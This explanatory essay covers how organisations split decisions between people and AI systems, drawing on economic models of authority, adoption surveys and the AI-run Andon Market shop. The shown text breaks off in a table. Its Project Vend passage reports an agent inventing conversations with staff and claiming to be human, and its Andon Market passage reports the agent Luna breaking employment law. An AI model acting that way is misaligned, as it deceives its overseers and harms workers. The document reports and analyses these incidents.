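# How organisations make decisions through networks of people and AI systems

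## What it means for an organisation to decide

An organisational decision commits the money, goods, staff or legal powers of a firm or public body to a course of action. For most of the last century, the economists, management scholars and engineers who studied such decisions could assume that people made them and machines at most supplied the figures. That assumption now fails in many ordinary cases. For example, a predictive model estimates a risk, another program drafts the terms, an employee glances at the result and approves it, and automated equipment acts on it. The outcome binds the organisation just as if one manager had made the decision alone, although it may be hard to identify who made it.

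Trade credit is a simple example. A small shop asks its wholesaler for £50,000 of goods on account, to be paid for in sixty days. If the shop pays, the wholesaler earns its margin and probably keeps a customer. If the shop fails before paying, the wholesaler loses the goods and will probably recover little of the money. Someone or something has to decide whether to supply the goods, and on what terms.

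### The steps of a decision

The shop receives a single yes or no, but reaching that answer involves several separate jobs inside the wholesaler, which different people can do. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), an influential economics paper, divides the process into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly).

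Their list starts with a proposal, so it leaves out the fact-finding that comes before one. It also treats choosing and ratifying as the same act, though in practice a clerk often picks an answer that a manager then confirms. Adding these distinctions gives six steps: gather information, propose options, choose, ratify, carry out, and monitor. For the shop's order, someone pulls the payment history and the latest accounts, then drafts the possible answers (the full £50,000, or £20,000 now and the rest after the first payment, or cash only). Someone picks one and asks for confirmation from whoever may commit that much of the firm's money. The firm ships the goods. Someone then checks whether the payment arrives and, over a longer period, whether the people granting credit make good decisions.

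Fama and Jensen were interested in who should carry out each step. They grouped initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesised that organisations whose decision-makers bear little of the financial consequence survive partly by separating management from control. A sales representative on commission gains from the £50,000 order and loses nothing if the shop defaults, so somebody else approves it. This separation is fairly mild, since the same person may propose some orders and approve others, as long as nobody has sole charge of both the management and the control of the same decision. They expected an exception in small firms where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge. Those people can sensibly carry out every step, provided they are also the main owners and so have their own money at risk.

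Read literally, this scheme calls for separate control of a machine's proposals, because the machine, like the sales representative, has no money at stake. But Fama and Jensen were worried about self-interest, and a scoring model earns no commission. The better reason to keep the program that made a proposal from ratifying it is that a program that checks its own estimate against the same data will tend to repeat its mistake.

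### Where machines enter the sequence

An organisation can automate any one of the steps without automating the others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that can be automated into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each of these can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate them to different degrees.

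The wholesaler could use AI for just one step in giving shops credit. It could buy software that only collects bank records, or a model that turns those records into a risk estimate, and leave the rest to staff. It could also run a robotic warehouse that ships whatever a human approves, or a program that watches for late payment. In any of these cases, it would be wrong or at least badly incomplete to say that AI decides which shops get credit. To understand a claim that "the AI decided", a reader needs to know which step the AI performed.

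Steps before the choice can also settle the outcome. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (2026), a review of 62 earlier works that has not been peer reviewed, describes algorithms that strongly shape what managers choose by filtering the options and ranking the priorities. Suppose software drops the full £50,000 from the list because the shop is new. A manager who then picks between £20,000 and cash only still makes a real choice, but from a list she did not write and may not know is incomplete.

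*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI in daily life and at work, distinguishes three things that the phrase "level of automation" combines. Execution is how much of the task the AI performs, collaboration is how much the person stays involved, and leadership is how much the AI directs the activity. Participants often described handing over large parts of a task while still making the decisions at the points that mattered. These are the stated wishes of individuals, and a firm in a hurry to release a product may divide the work differently. The distinction is still useful because software can do nearly all of the work on the shop's order without directing any of it.

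### Formal and real authority

Every organisation has decision rights, which are rules, written or not, about who may propose, approve, carry out or stop a decision. Delegation means giving a person or a machine the right to decide within stated limits, as when a junior clerk or a program may approve orders of up to £5,000.

Holding the right and controlling the outcome can come apart. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the recognised right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. The gap between them comes from information. A superior can always reverse her subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows far more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, because whatever she picked instead might well be worse. So she rubber-stamps his proposal. Nothing in this requires laziness; given what she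 knows, approving is the best she can do. Overload widens the gap. A superior with too many matters under her has no time to learn about each, and ends up endorsing proposals that she would have refused had she looked into them. Urgency has a similar effect. (Aghion and Tirole go on to model when a superior gains by giving the formal right away as well.)

The argument carries over to machines with little change. A credit manager who has two hundred orders to clear before noon, each with a score beside it, will probably approve most of those that score well. She keeps formal authority, but real authority has passed to the people who chose the score's data and threshold. Rules can have the same effect even when nobody is overloaded. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that authority can attach to machine outputs through delegation and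 organisational rules, even where the system has no human-like understanding of its role. If the wholesaler requires a director's signature on any order scoring under 60, the score has authority even if nobody trusts it.

Economists disagree about how firmly an organisation can give authority away. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overrule a subordinate, so formal authority sits only at the top and any delegation is informal. Aghion and Tirole allow that a contract may give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. For machines, the first view seems closer to the truth, since organisations make no promises to programs and management can change a program's limits overnight, though it has to notice that they need changing.

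### AI agents and multi-agent systems

A scoring model only takes in a case and returns a number, while an AI agent pursues a task over several steps and can act through software tools, for instance by searching a company register, writing to a customer or entering an instruction in the warehouse system. AI agents are usually built on a language model. Economists, however, use "agent" to mean a person who acts for someone else, and Yasseri and colleagues count even recommender systems as artificial agents. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or share files to produce one result. Often one of them is a coordinating agent, which splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles or checks the results.

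Designers tend to give these agents job titles. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with multi-agent systems for research, points out that labels such as planner, critic or analyst describe an expected function but may leave decision rights unspecified. The same could happen at the wholesaler, where an agent called a "risk critic" might be able to block the shop's order or only to attach a comment to it.

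### Ways of combining people and machines

*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) gives the best-known classification. It distinguishes full delegation to a machine, a sequence in which machine and human take turns, and aggregation of machine and human decisions. Either the machine or the human can go first in the sequence, so there are four arrangements in practice. *How I use artificial intelligence to make better decisions in business* (Ariño, 2025) gives examples for managers.

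| Arrangement | Ariño's illustration | The shop's order |
|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Software sets airline prices with no human intervention | Software grants or refuses the credit |
| Machine, then human | A system detects possible bank fraud and analysts review the suspicious cases | A model recommends a credit limit and the manager chooses |
| Human, then machine | People generate options and AI evaluates which have the most potential | Sales staff nominate shops for credit and a model picks among them |
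| Aggregation | AI acts as one more adviser on the choice of a chief executive | Manager and model each name a limit and the firm takes the average |

The table's last row, aggregation, covers two accounts that give the AI very different amounts of power. In Ariño's account, the AI never has the final say. *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary et al., 2023) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a human and an AI work on the same prediction problem and a rule such as averaging or unanimity combines their answers. If a manager hears the model's figure and then does as she likes, the arrangement is hard to distinguish from machine-then-human. If the firm takes the average, her £50,000 and the model's £10,000 become £30,000 whether she agrees or not.

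To help choose among the arrangements, Shrestha and colleagues compare human and machine decision-making on five factors: how specific the search space is, how interpretable the process and outcome are, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision is, and how replicable it is. For the shop's order, two factors favour the machine, because whether this shop will pay is a specific question and some version of it comes up every day. The other three favour a person, because there are only a few possible answers, an hour's delay does little harm, and the shopkeeper may well ask for a reason.

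None of the five factors measures how serious a mistake would be. An order for £50 and an order for £50,000 can be alike on all five. Parasuraman and colleagues included this among their criteria for automating, but only as a secondary one. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, gives it more prominence by sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk. Under that scheme, the large order is "consequential", meaning well defined but high-risk, and the small one is "routine".

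The typology classifies arrangements but does not show which ones work. There is little experimental evidence on full delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which involved any structured delegation of decision authority.

### One order, decided three ways

In the oldest version, one credit manager does nearly everything. She has the shop's file, she has met the owner, and she has heard from another supplier that the shop was slow to pay last spring. Fama and Jensen would call much of this specific information, meaning it is detailed and hard to pass on. She decides on orders up to her limit, and the finance director signs off on larger ones. Either can stop an order until the lorry leaves, and a driver who finds the shop shuttered can still ring in. Roughly the same people hold formal and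 real authority. The weakness is that a bad day or a grudge directly affects the decision.

Then the wholesaler subscribes to a credit score. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers in this position, which had nearly 500,000 customers in total. The suppliers sent monthly figures on what customers owed them to a platform called Credit2B, which pooled these with financial statements and other data. A neural network classed customers as late or timely payers, and the platform used this to produce a score and a recommended credit line for each customer. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider, set to the machine's recommendation, and told them to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. Those suppliers' lending then moved further from the recommended lines, and the increase in deviation was 18%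 larger than in the group without the slider. This small change to the screen gave some real authority back to people. (Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.)

When a model scores the shop, it draws on how the shop pays its other suppliers, most of which the manager could never find out. But the manager knows what the owner told her about losing his lease, which is in no data set. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers at a lender to small businesses added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more of this soft information. The manager still formally makes the decision, but how far she does so in practice depends on how much time she has and whether she knows anything the model lacks. She can stop the order as before, but she cannot stop the vendor from retraining the model, which might shift the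 recommended limits of thousands of shops overnight.

In the latest version, a coordinating agent receives the order and assigns the work. One AI agent gathers the records, another assesses the risk, and a third sets terms, such as £30,000 of goods now with payment due in thirty days. A fourth sends a release instruction to the warehouse, where automated equipment picks and loads the goods. No agent needs to have all the information, and the information they use differs in age. The risk agent may have used a full set of records from last week, while the release agent has only this morning's ledger.

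A recent view of part of a situation can be better than an older view of all of it. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an example in which an agent estimates the current average of two independent, fluctuating signals of equal variance σ². One fresh reading leaves an expected squared error of σ²/4, because half of the average is missing. Both readings from a time τ ago leave an error of (σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T)), where T measures how slowly the signals change. The single fresh reading is more accurate once τ exceeds about 0.35T. If T were ten days for the shop's finances, one current figure would give a better estimate than a complete file more than three and a half days old. This comparison assumes that an agent must pick one view. An agent that keeps the fresh figure and also receives the old file can do at least as well as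 with either alone, so it would be better for the wholesaler's agents to pass on records with their dates as well as a verdict.

It is now harder to say who chose the £30,000. The terms agent produced the figure, but the risk estimate may have left it few alternatives, and the finance director, who still has formal authority, approved the limits within which all of them work. The credit manager may have the right to hold any order, but she can use it only if she learns of this one before the equipment loads it, which could take only minutes. Equipment that moves any pallet with a valid release code will not stop the order either, unless someone has built in a check, such as a hold on every release above £25,000 until a named person confirms it.

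## Which decisions organisations have handed over so far

Organisations let machines make binding decisions long before AI agents existed. When somebody pays by card, software at the issuing bank checks the purchase for signs of fraud and approves or refuses it within seconds, before any employee sees it. Airlines have used software since the 1980s to decide how many seats to sell at each fare. Ride-hailing companies use a program to choose which driver gets a trip. In the United States, lenders have been able to buy a general-purpose credit score since 1989, and in 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, introduced programs that check whether a loan meets their standards.

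Most of these decisions were easy to hand over for the same reasons. The machine picks from a short list of options written in advance, often just approve or refuse. Each decision involves little money relative to the organisation's finances, and there are so many decisions that a badly set threshold soon shows up in the figures. Customers will also complain if a bank blocks too many legitimate purchases.

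Credit scores are a less clear case, because one lender may automatically refuse every applicant who scores below 620, while another's staff consider the score along with the rest of the file. A list of which organisations have bought which software would therefore not show which decisions they have handed over.

These older systems probably still make most of the decisions that organisations have handed over. AI agents are harder to classify because nobody lists everything they may do. A fraud filter can only approve or refuse a payment, but an agent with a company card can buy anything the card will pay for. The organisation has to control the agent through limits, such as a budget or a rule about when to ask a person, and through the people who monitor it.

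### What the adoption surveys measure

The consulting firm McKinsey runs an annual survey of how companies use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers from 1,719 people in May and June. Of the respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at about 22%. The share of large organisations with no agents at all fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth seems to have come from firms that were already trying agents out.

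The 40% includes any large firm that is scaling agents in at least one function, and the shares for individual functions are lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* also reports that, across firms of all sizes, 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Manufacturing had the lowest share, at 3%.

More importantly for decision rights, "scaling" describes how widely a firm uses a tool. The survey lists it after "experimenting" and "piloting", and none of the stages specifies what the tool may do without approval. The survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which describes what they can do, not what they are permitted to do. If the wholesaler had an agent in every branch preparing credit files for managers, who still made every decision, it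 would be scaling agents without having delegated any decisions. A rival that let one agent grant credit in one branch would only be piloting, even though it had delegated much more authority.

One survey question touches on authority by asking whether the organisation has determined how and when a model's outputs need a human in the loop, for example to check their accuracy. A firm could truthfully agree if a person approves every action, or if someone only looks at a sample once a month. Half of the respondents who use AI in their own work said it helps them make better decisions, which suggests that they still make those decisions.

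Official statistics also show little about how much authority organisations have given AI systems. The US Census Bureau, for instance, has asked firms in its regular business survey whether they use AI, but the answer doesn't show what the AI is allowed to decide. To measure that, researchers would have to ask how large a commitment a system can make before a person must approve it, and how often that person refuses. No large official or academic survey appears to have included both questions.

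McKinsey's profit figures changed less. In 2026, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit) to AI. IT Brief Australia reported 39% for 2025, and the two-point difference is probably noise. Only about 6% attributed 5% or more of EBIT to AI and called its effect significant. These "high performers" were more than three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents in most functions. But there were only 92 of them, and a well-run company might both earn more from AI and adopt agents sooner.

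The flat profit figure is consistent with agents mostly doing supporting work inside departments such as IT. It does not rule out that firms have handed over a lot of authority, since a firm can delegate an important decision and gain nothing from it.

Plans are a less reliable guide than reports of current use. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in respondents does not explain the gap. There is similar reason to doubt a company's announcement that agents will soon run its purchasing.

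Surveys of company projects can also miss delegation that the company did not choose. Gilman (2025), writing in *Fortune*, raised the possibility that managers are asking AI whether to fire people, and warned that employees might use AI to guide decisions in ways their employers do not expect. If a manager usually follows the AI's answer, some of her real authority has moved to a chatbot without anyone in the organisation deciding that it should.

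### From a vending machine to a shop

Andon Labs, a start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, has tried to hand over a whole business to an AI agent. Its first well-known attempt was Project Vend, a collaboration with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Claude ran a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, gave goods away, and reported conversations with staff that never happened. At one point it claimed to be human and tried to contact Anthropic's security team. The most anyone could lose on the vending machine was a fairly small sum.

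The company then moved on to shops and cafés. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive in these businesses, and sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, opened on 1 April 2026 on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Andon Labs gave its agent, Luna, a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and held about 20 job interviews by video call with the camera off. Andon Labs formally employs the people Luna selected and guarantees their pay.

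The handover has gone furthest in routine trading. Luna, an AI agent that runs a shop, sets the prices, orders the goods, plans the shifts and controls the banking, bookkeeping and security cameras, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report. A post written in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists tinned seafood, greeting cards and rota changes among the things Luna approved without a human signing them off first, while broken tools and strategic uncertainties go to "the Board". The post is the agent's own output, so it is weak evidence about who really decided. But Luna's mistakes suggest that nobody was checking very closely. Luna had no staff scheduled for the opening day, SFist (2026) reported. Within the month, Bloomberg ran the headline *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna also priced a history of the atomic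 bomb at $48 when it normally sells for $25.

The lab kept some controls. A separate system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule, and they can step in through a messaging channel. They have had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the employees watched for violations themselves.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

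On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee, for the first time as far as the company knew. The case drew wide coverage, and its details affect who can be said to have made the decision.

Luna had written an employee handbook after the lab asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning under the handbook, and further lateness could then bring reduced hours or dismissal. The handbook then "disappeared" from the agent's limited working memory. One employee went on to arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. (Some retellings say the worker missed those shifts, but Andon Labs, whose report *Time* cited, says the worker was late.) One Sunday, working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused each incident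 and gave no warning.

Eventually the lab asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a documented verbal warning, because no earlier formal step was on file. The lab replied that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. *Time* magazine saw the management logs for Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays the magazine's findings, reports that the lab's manager also asked Luna to "think about if this is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this question, which Petersson admitted to *Time* was "leading".

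NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

So people raised the matter, supplied the fact that changed the recommendation, hinted at the answer, approved it and carried it out. Luna made the recommendation and, in a weak sense, the choice. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's rubber-stamping superior, the people at Andon Market knew more than Luna, their subordinate, because they had the handbook in mind and knew about the earlier conversations. They held formal authority as the legal employer, and they seem to have held most of the real authority too.

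In The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs describes the firing as "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". The lab says it had not been sure a current model would make such a decision at all. It replayed the situation on seven leading models and reported that the most advanced would have made the same decision, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This is decent evidence that a current model will recommend dismissal once a person gives it the record and asks, but not that a model would raise the matter by itself.

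What happened afterwards suggests that Luna would not. In a separate incident in July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue". etailment puts the total at 27 late arrivals without a warning. By then the lab had changed the underlying model more than once. SFist named Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, the lab named Opus 4.8 for the dismissal, and News Anyway names Claude Fable 5 for the July incident. (The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Sonnet 4.6 for the dismissal, but the lab's own statement is the better source.) The leniency continued through these changes, so it probably does not come from one faulty model.

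Luna could act quickly on a single event. When the same employee left during a shift and the camera showed the shop empty with the door open, Luna told the worker to come back at once. The employee's lateness became a problem only as a pattern over many shifts, because each instance looked excusable. A manager has to notice such a pattern before deciding what to do about it, and in this case a person noticed it rather than Luna.

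The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. *Time* attributed this partly to lenient management, but that was probably not the main cause. The shop had an income of about $20,000, so it must have spent roughly $59,000. If the rent came out of the same account, five months of it would make up nearly two-thirds of that spending. The AI itself cost about $20,000, as much as the shop's income.

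Employees disagreed about what it was like to work under Luna. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Another, Felix Carson, told *Time* that it was "nauseating" and that he stayed because he needed the work. Future AI managers may be harsher than Luna. Petersson says that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless, and in the lab's tests the more ruthless ones made more profit, so an owner who wanted a profitable shop would have a reason to choose one.

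### AI systems on boards of directors

Two organisations have announced a handover at board level. International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, said in early 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would join its board as a non-voting observer. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in October 2025 that a system called SKAI would sit on its board with a vote.

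A board observer can only advise, and the directors can ignore its advice. A vote does confer a decision right, though a small one. On a board of nine that decides by simple majority, one member's vote changes the result only if the other eight split four against four. If those eight voted independently and at random, that would happen about 27% of the time. The true figure is probably far lower, because directors do not vote at random and boards tend to reach agreement before a vote.

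Neither organisation appears to have made public a decision whose outcome depended on its system. If that ever happens, whoever chose the system's data and instructions might in effect have had an extra vote. Until then, the two appointments are better evidence of how these organisations want to be seen than of who makes their decisions.

### What cases and surveys cannot establish

A case report can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. The public knows about Andon Market because Andon Labs chose to announce it, and the lab has reasons to want attention. Its page at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". It also presents itself as a safety company, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives its aim as exposing safety problems before they cause widespread harm. Either a dramatic success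 or an instructive failure would therefore help the company. A firm whose agent approves refunds has no reason to announce it, so the most ordinary handovers are the least likely to be reported.

Surveys cover more firms but rely on what the respondents know. About 44% of the people in McKinsey's sample who use AI in their own work held C-level posts, such as chief executive or finance director. They can probably say what the rules are, but real authority depends on whether a junior clerk reads the file before approving the AI's answer, and senior executives are badly placed to know that.

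Records of the decisions themselves would be better evidence if they showed what the system proposed, whether anyone could have changed it, and how often anyone did. Costello and colleagues had something close to this for trade credit, with data on both recommended and actual lending.

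## Who should hold the right to decide

When an employee and an AI favour different options, the firm needs a rule for whose option goes ahead. The rule also affects how good the options are, because people search harder for a good option when they expect to get their way. A firm that gives the right to decide to whichever of them chooses better can therefore still lose out if the other stops searching.

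### Why a boss might give up the right

The standard model of this trade-off comes from Aghion and Tirole. A principal (the boss) and an agent (here a human subordinate) can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither person would pick one blindly, so each spends effort finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and a failed search reveals nothing.

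The interests of the boss and her subordinate overlap only in part. She gets B from her own favourite project and αB on average from his, where α lies between 0 and 1. He gets b from his own favourite and βb from hers.

If the boss keeps formal authority, she picks her favourite option, worth B to her, whenever her own search succeeds, which happens with probability E. If only her subordinate's search succeeds, she approves his proposal, which is worth αB to her. His search succeeds with probability e, so she expects EB + (1 − E)eαB, leaving aside the cost of her search. If she permanently gives him the right to decide, he picks his favourite whenever his search succeeds and otherwise takes her suggestion, so she expects eαB + (1 − e)EB. Who holds the right affects the decision only when both searches succeed.

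If the boss and her subordinate kept searching as hard as before, delegation could only lower the boss's payoff, since she would get αB instead of B whenever both searches succeeded. In return, she gets more effort from him. While she can overrule him, finding his favourite helps him only if her search fails, so extra effort is worth (1 − E)b to him. Once she cannot, finding it helps him even if her search succeeds, because he gets b instead of βb, and the value of extra effort rises to (1 − βE)b. She searches less, because his finds now displace hers.

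A boss should therefore be more willing to delegate a decision when it matters more to her subordinate than to her, when she can trust him, or when she has little experience of her own. If E is at least as high as α, she should keep the right to decide. If she delegated it, she would prefer him to find nothing, so she would have no reason to encourage him to look.

A boss can also encourage a subordinate while keeping the right to decide, but she has to convince him that she won't interfere. Aghion and Tirole show that she benefits from taking on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. Her overload is more convincing than a promise to stay away, because she could break the promise whenever it suited her, but an overloaded boss lacks the time to interfere. Alternatively, she can let him act without asking and stop him afterwards at some cost. She will then step in only when the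 loss is large, as when a wholesaler lets its clerks release orders and recalls a lorry only after a serious mistake.

### Replacing the boss's search with an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) keeps most of this model but has an AI do the boss's searching. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability E, at no extra cost, and the employee knows E. The firm announces whether the AI or the employee has priority, and the employee then decides how hard to search. If the AI has priority, she may "fall asleep at the wheel" and search less.

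Putting invented numbers into their formulas illustrates the problem. The employee has probability e of finding an option, and searching reduces her payoff by e²/2. She gains 1 if the firm chooses her option and 0.5 if it chooses the AI's. Her option is worth 0.8 to the firm and the AI's is worth 1. If neither she nor the AI finds an option, everyone gets zero.

With AI priority, her effort benefits her only when the AI finds nothing. She increases e until the cost of a little more effort, e, equals the gain, 1 − E, so e = 1 − E. If she has priority, a successful search gives her 1 instead of the 0.5E she could expect from the AI, so e = 1 − 0.5E. The firm's expected payoff is E + 0.8(1 − E)e with AI priority and 0.8e + (1 − e)E with hers.

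| AI's chance of success (E) | Her effort, AI priority | Firm's gain, AI priority | Her effort, her priority | Firm's gain, her priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.832 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

When the AI finds an option half the time (E = 0.5), the firm should give the employee priority, even though the AI's option is better than hers. Priority leads her to put in more effort, which matters because the AI fails so often. At E = 0.8, the firm should give the AI priority. Her effort under AI priority is then only 0.2, down from 0.5 at E = 0.5, but the firm rarely needs her option, and giving her priority would often replace an option worth 1 with one worth 0.8. The two arrangements are equally good at E = 2/3. Because the AI's option is always the better one, the choice changes there only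 because motivating her becomes less valuable.

The top row is more surprising. With no AI, the firm gets 0.80, which is more than it gets from either arrangement when the AI succeeds half the time. The AI is free and never picks badly, and the firm is still worse off for having it, because the employee relaxes. In this example the firm needs an AI with E above 0.75, and must give it priority, before it gains anything at all. (The numbers flatter the firm without AI, since she then searches until she is certain to find something.)

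Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have. If the AI has priority and the employee's effort responds strongly, the firm might choose an "unreliable AI", which leaves her more to do. If she has priority, it might even choose an "antagonistic AI", biased towards options she dislikes, so that she works to avoid them. This seems rather silly in the extreme case where the AI's option is worth nothing to her. She would search until she always found her own option, and the firm would get 0.80 by having an AI that it never used.

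### What the reversal depends on

Giving the employee priority can be better for the firm only because it changes her effort. If e were the same under both arrangements, AI priority would never be worse for the firm. The value of E at which the two arrangements tie also depends on how closely her interests match the firm's. If her option were worth 0.7 to the firm instead of 0.8, the AI should have priority once E passed 0.25. At 0.9, E would have to pass 0.875. Few firms could estimate the value of an employee's ideas that precisely, so the model is more useful for identifying what to ask than for setting a cut-off.

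Athey and colleagues also assume that the employee never quits. At E = 0.8, taking priority away from her gains the firm 0.032 but lowers her payoff by 0.16, after allowing for her effort. If both figures were in the same unit of money and she had only just been willing to stay, the firm would have to raise her pay by five times its gain to keep her. Aghion and Tirole treat this as a separate reason to delegate, because people will accept less pay, or less say over other decisions, in exchange for control over decisions they care about.

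The example also treats any effort she saves as lost to the firm. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who can spend the saved effort on other projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises their joint performance. If she overrates it, she withdraws too much effort from each project, and over some range a better AI makes the results worse. This model seems closer to the position of a credit manager with two hundred orders to clear, while Athey and colleagues' model suits a single large decision.

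A firm usually cannot see how hard someone works, so it cannot pay for effort directly, and paying for correct results works badly when the AI is good. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a worker who checks an AI's answers. Checking improves the result only when the AI is wrong, so if the AI's error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, a simple bonus for correct answers must become a hundred times larger to keep her checking as hard. They prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem, although a cleverer rule might slow the growth in payments. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier found a version of the same result, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the human-AI contracting paradox.

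Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong answers in a small fraction of cases and paying the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. If she catches an error with probability e, at a cost of e²/2, and cares only about her average pay, she will set e equal to that fraction times the bonus, however accurate the AI is. For example, planting errors in 5% of cases and paying a bonus of 10 would give e = 0.5. This is a much better idea than buying a worse AI, because the firm already knows the right answers to the cases where it plants errors. It depends on the worker being unable to tell which errors were planted.

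Whether an employee uses her priority also depends on when she sees the AI's answer. In Athey and colleagues' model, she chooses her effort before she hears from the AI. In many offices she sees its answer first, and she may then accept it even if she has priority. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explains that this can be rational even when her own answer would be more accurate, because the improvement may not justify the effort. Suppose a right answer is worth £100 to her, and she would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%. Working it out herself gains her £5 on average, so if she would want more than £5 to do that work, she accepts the AI's answer, whether or not she has the formal authority to decide.

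None of these models shows how large the effects are in real firms. Athey and colleagues offer no data. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on people working with AI and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority. Chen and colleagues' finding on soft information fits the idea that an employee's own search is useful, but they did not compare firms that gave priority to loan officers with firms that gave it to the model.

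### Authority that changes with performance

So far E has been a known, fixed number. In practice a firm has to estimate it, and it can change when the vendor updates the model or economic conditions change. One response is to adjust the AI's authority as the evidence changes. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy for doing this and tries it on investment portfolios.

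The AI supplies a probability for each possible state of the world, a recommended action, and a statement of its confidence. The firm adds a recommendation from an older process that it has validated separately, along with a measure of how reliable the AI has been. The policy then takes a weighted average of the two recommendations, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on the AI's. If the AI recommends £50,000 of credit for the shop, the wholesaler's usual formula recommends £20,000, and w is 0.3, the shop gets £29,000.

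The policy updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It takes the previous probability of each state, adjusts it for how often one state turns into another, multiplies it by the AI's new probability for that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the wholesaler puts the chance of a downturn at 10% before seeing the AI's estimate of 70%. The two products are 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for a downturn and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for normal trade. The new estimate is 0.07/0.34, or about 21%, because the low earlier estimate limits the effect of a single alarming reading.

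Dixon's policy chooses the AI's weight from a short menu, picking the one with the best expected return over time after deducting penalties. These penalties cover operating risk, departures from the older process, the cost of intervening, and relying on the AI while beliefs are shaky. The policy has no fixed threshold, such as handing over control whenever the AI's stated confidence passes 90%. A cautious firm sets higher penalties. In a replay of historical market data, raising the penalty for shaky beliefs from 0.5 to 2.5 lowered the AI's average weight from 0.75 to 0.54.

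Dixon also ran 500 market simulations for each of four kinds of AI. The average annual growth of the portfolio was as follows.

| Simulated AI | Older process alone | AI alone | Blend chosen by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
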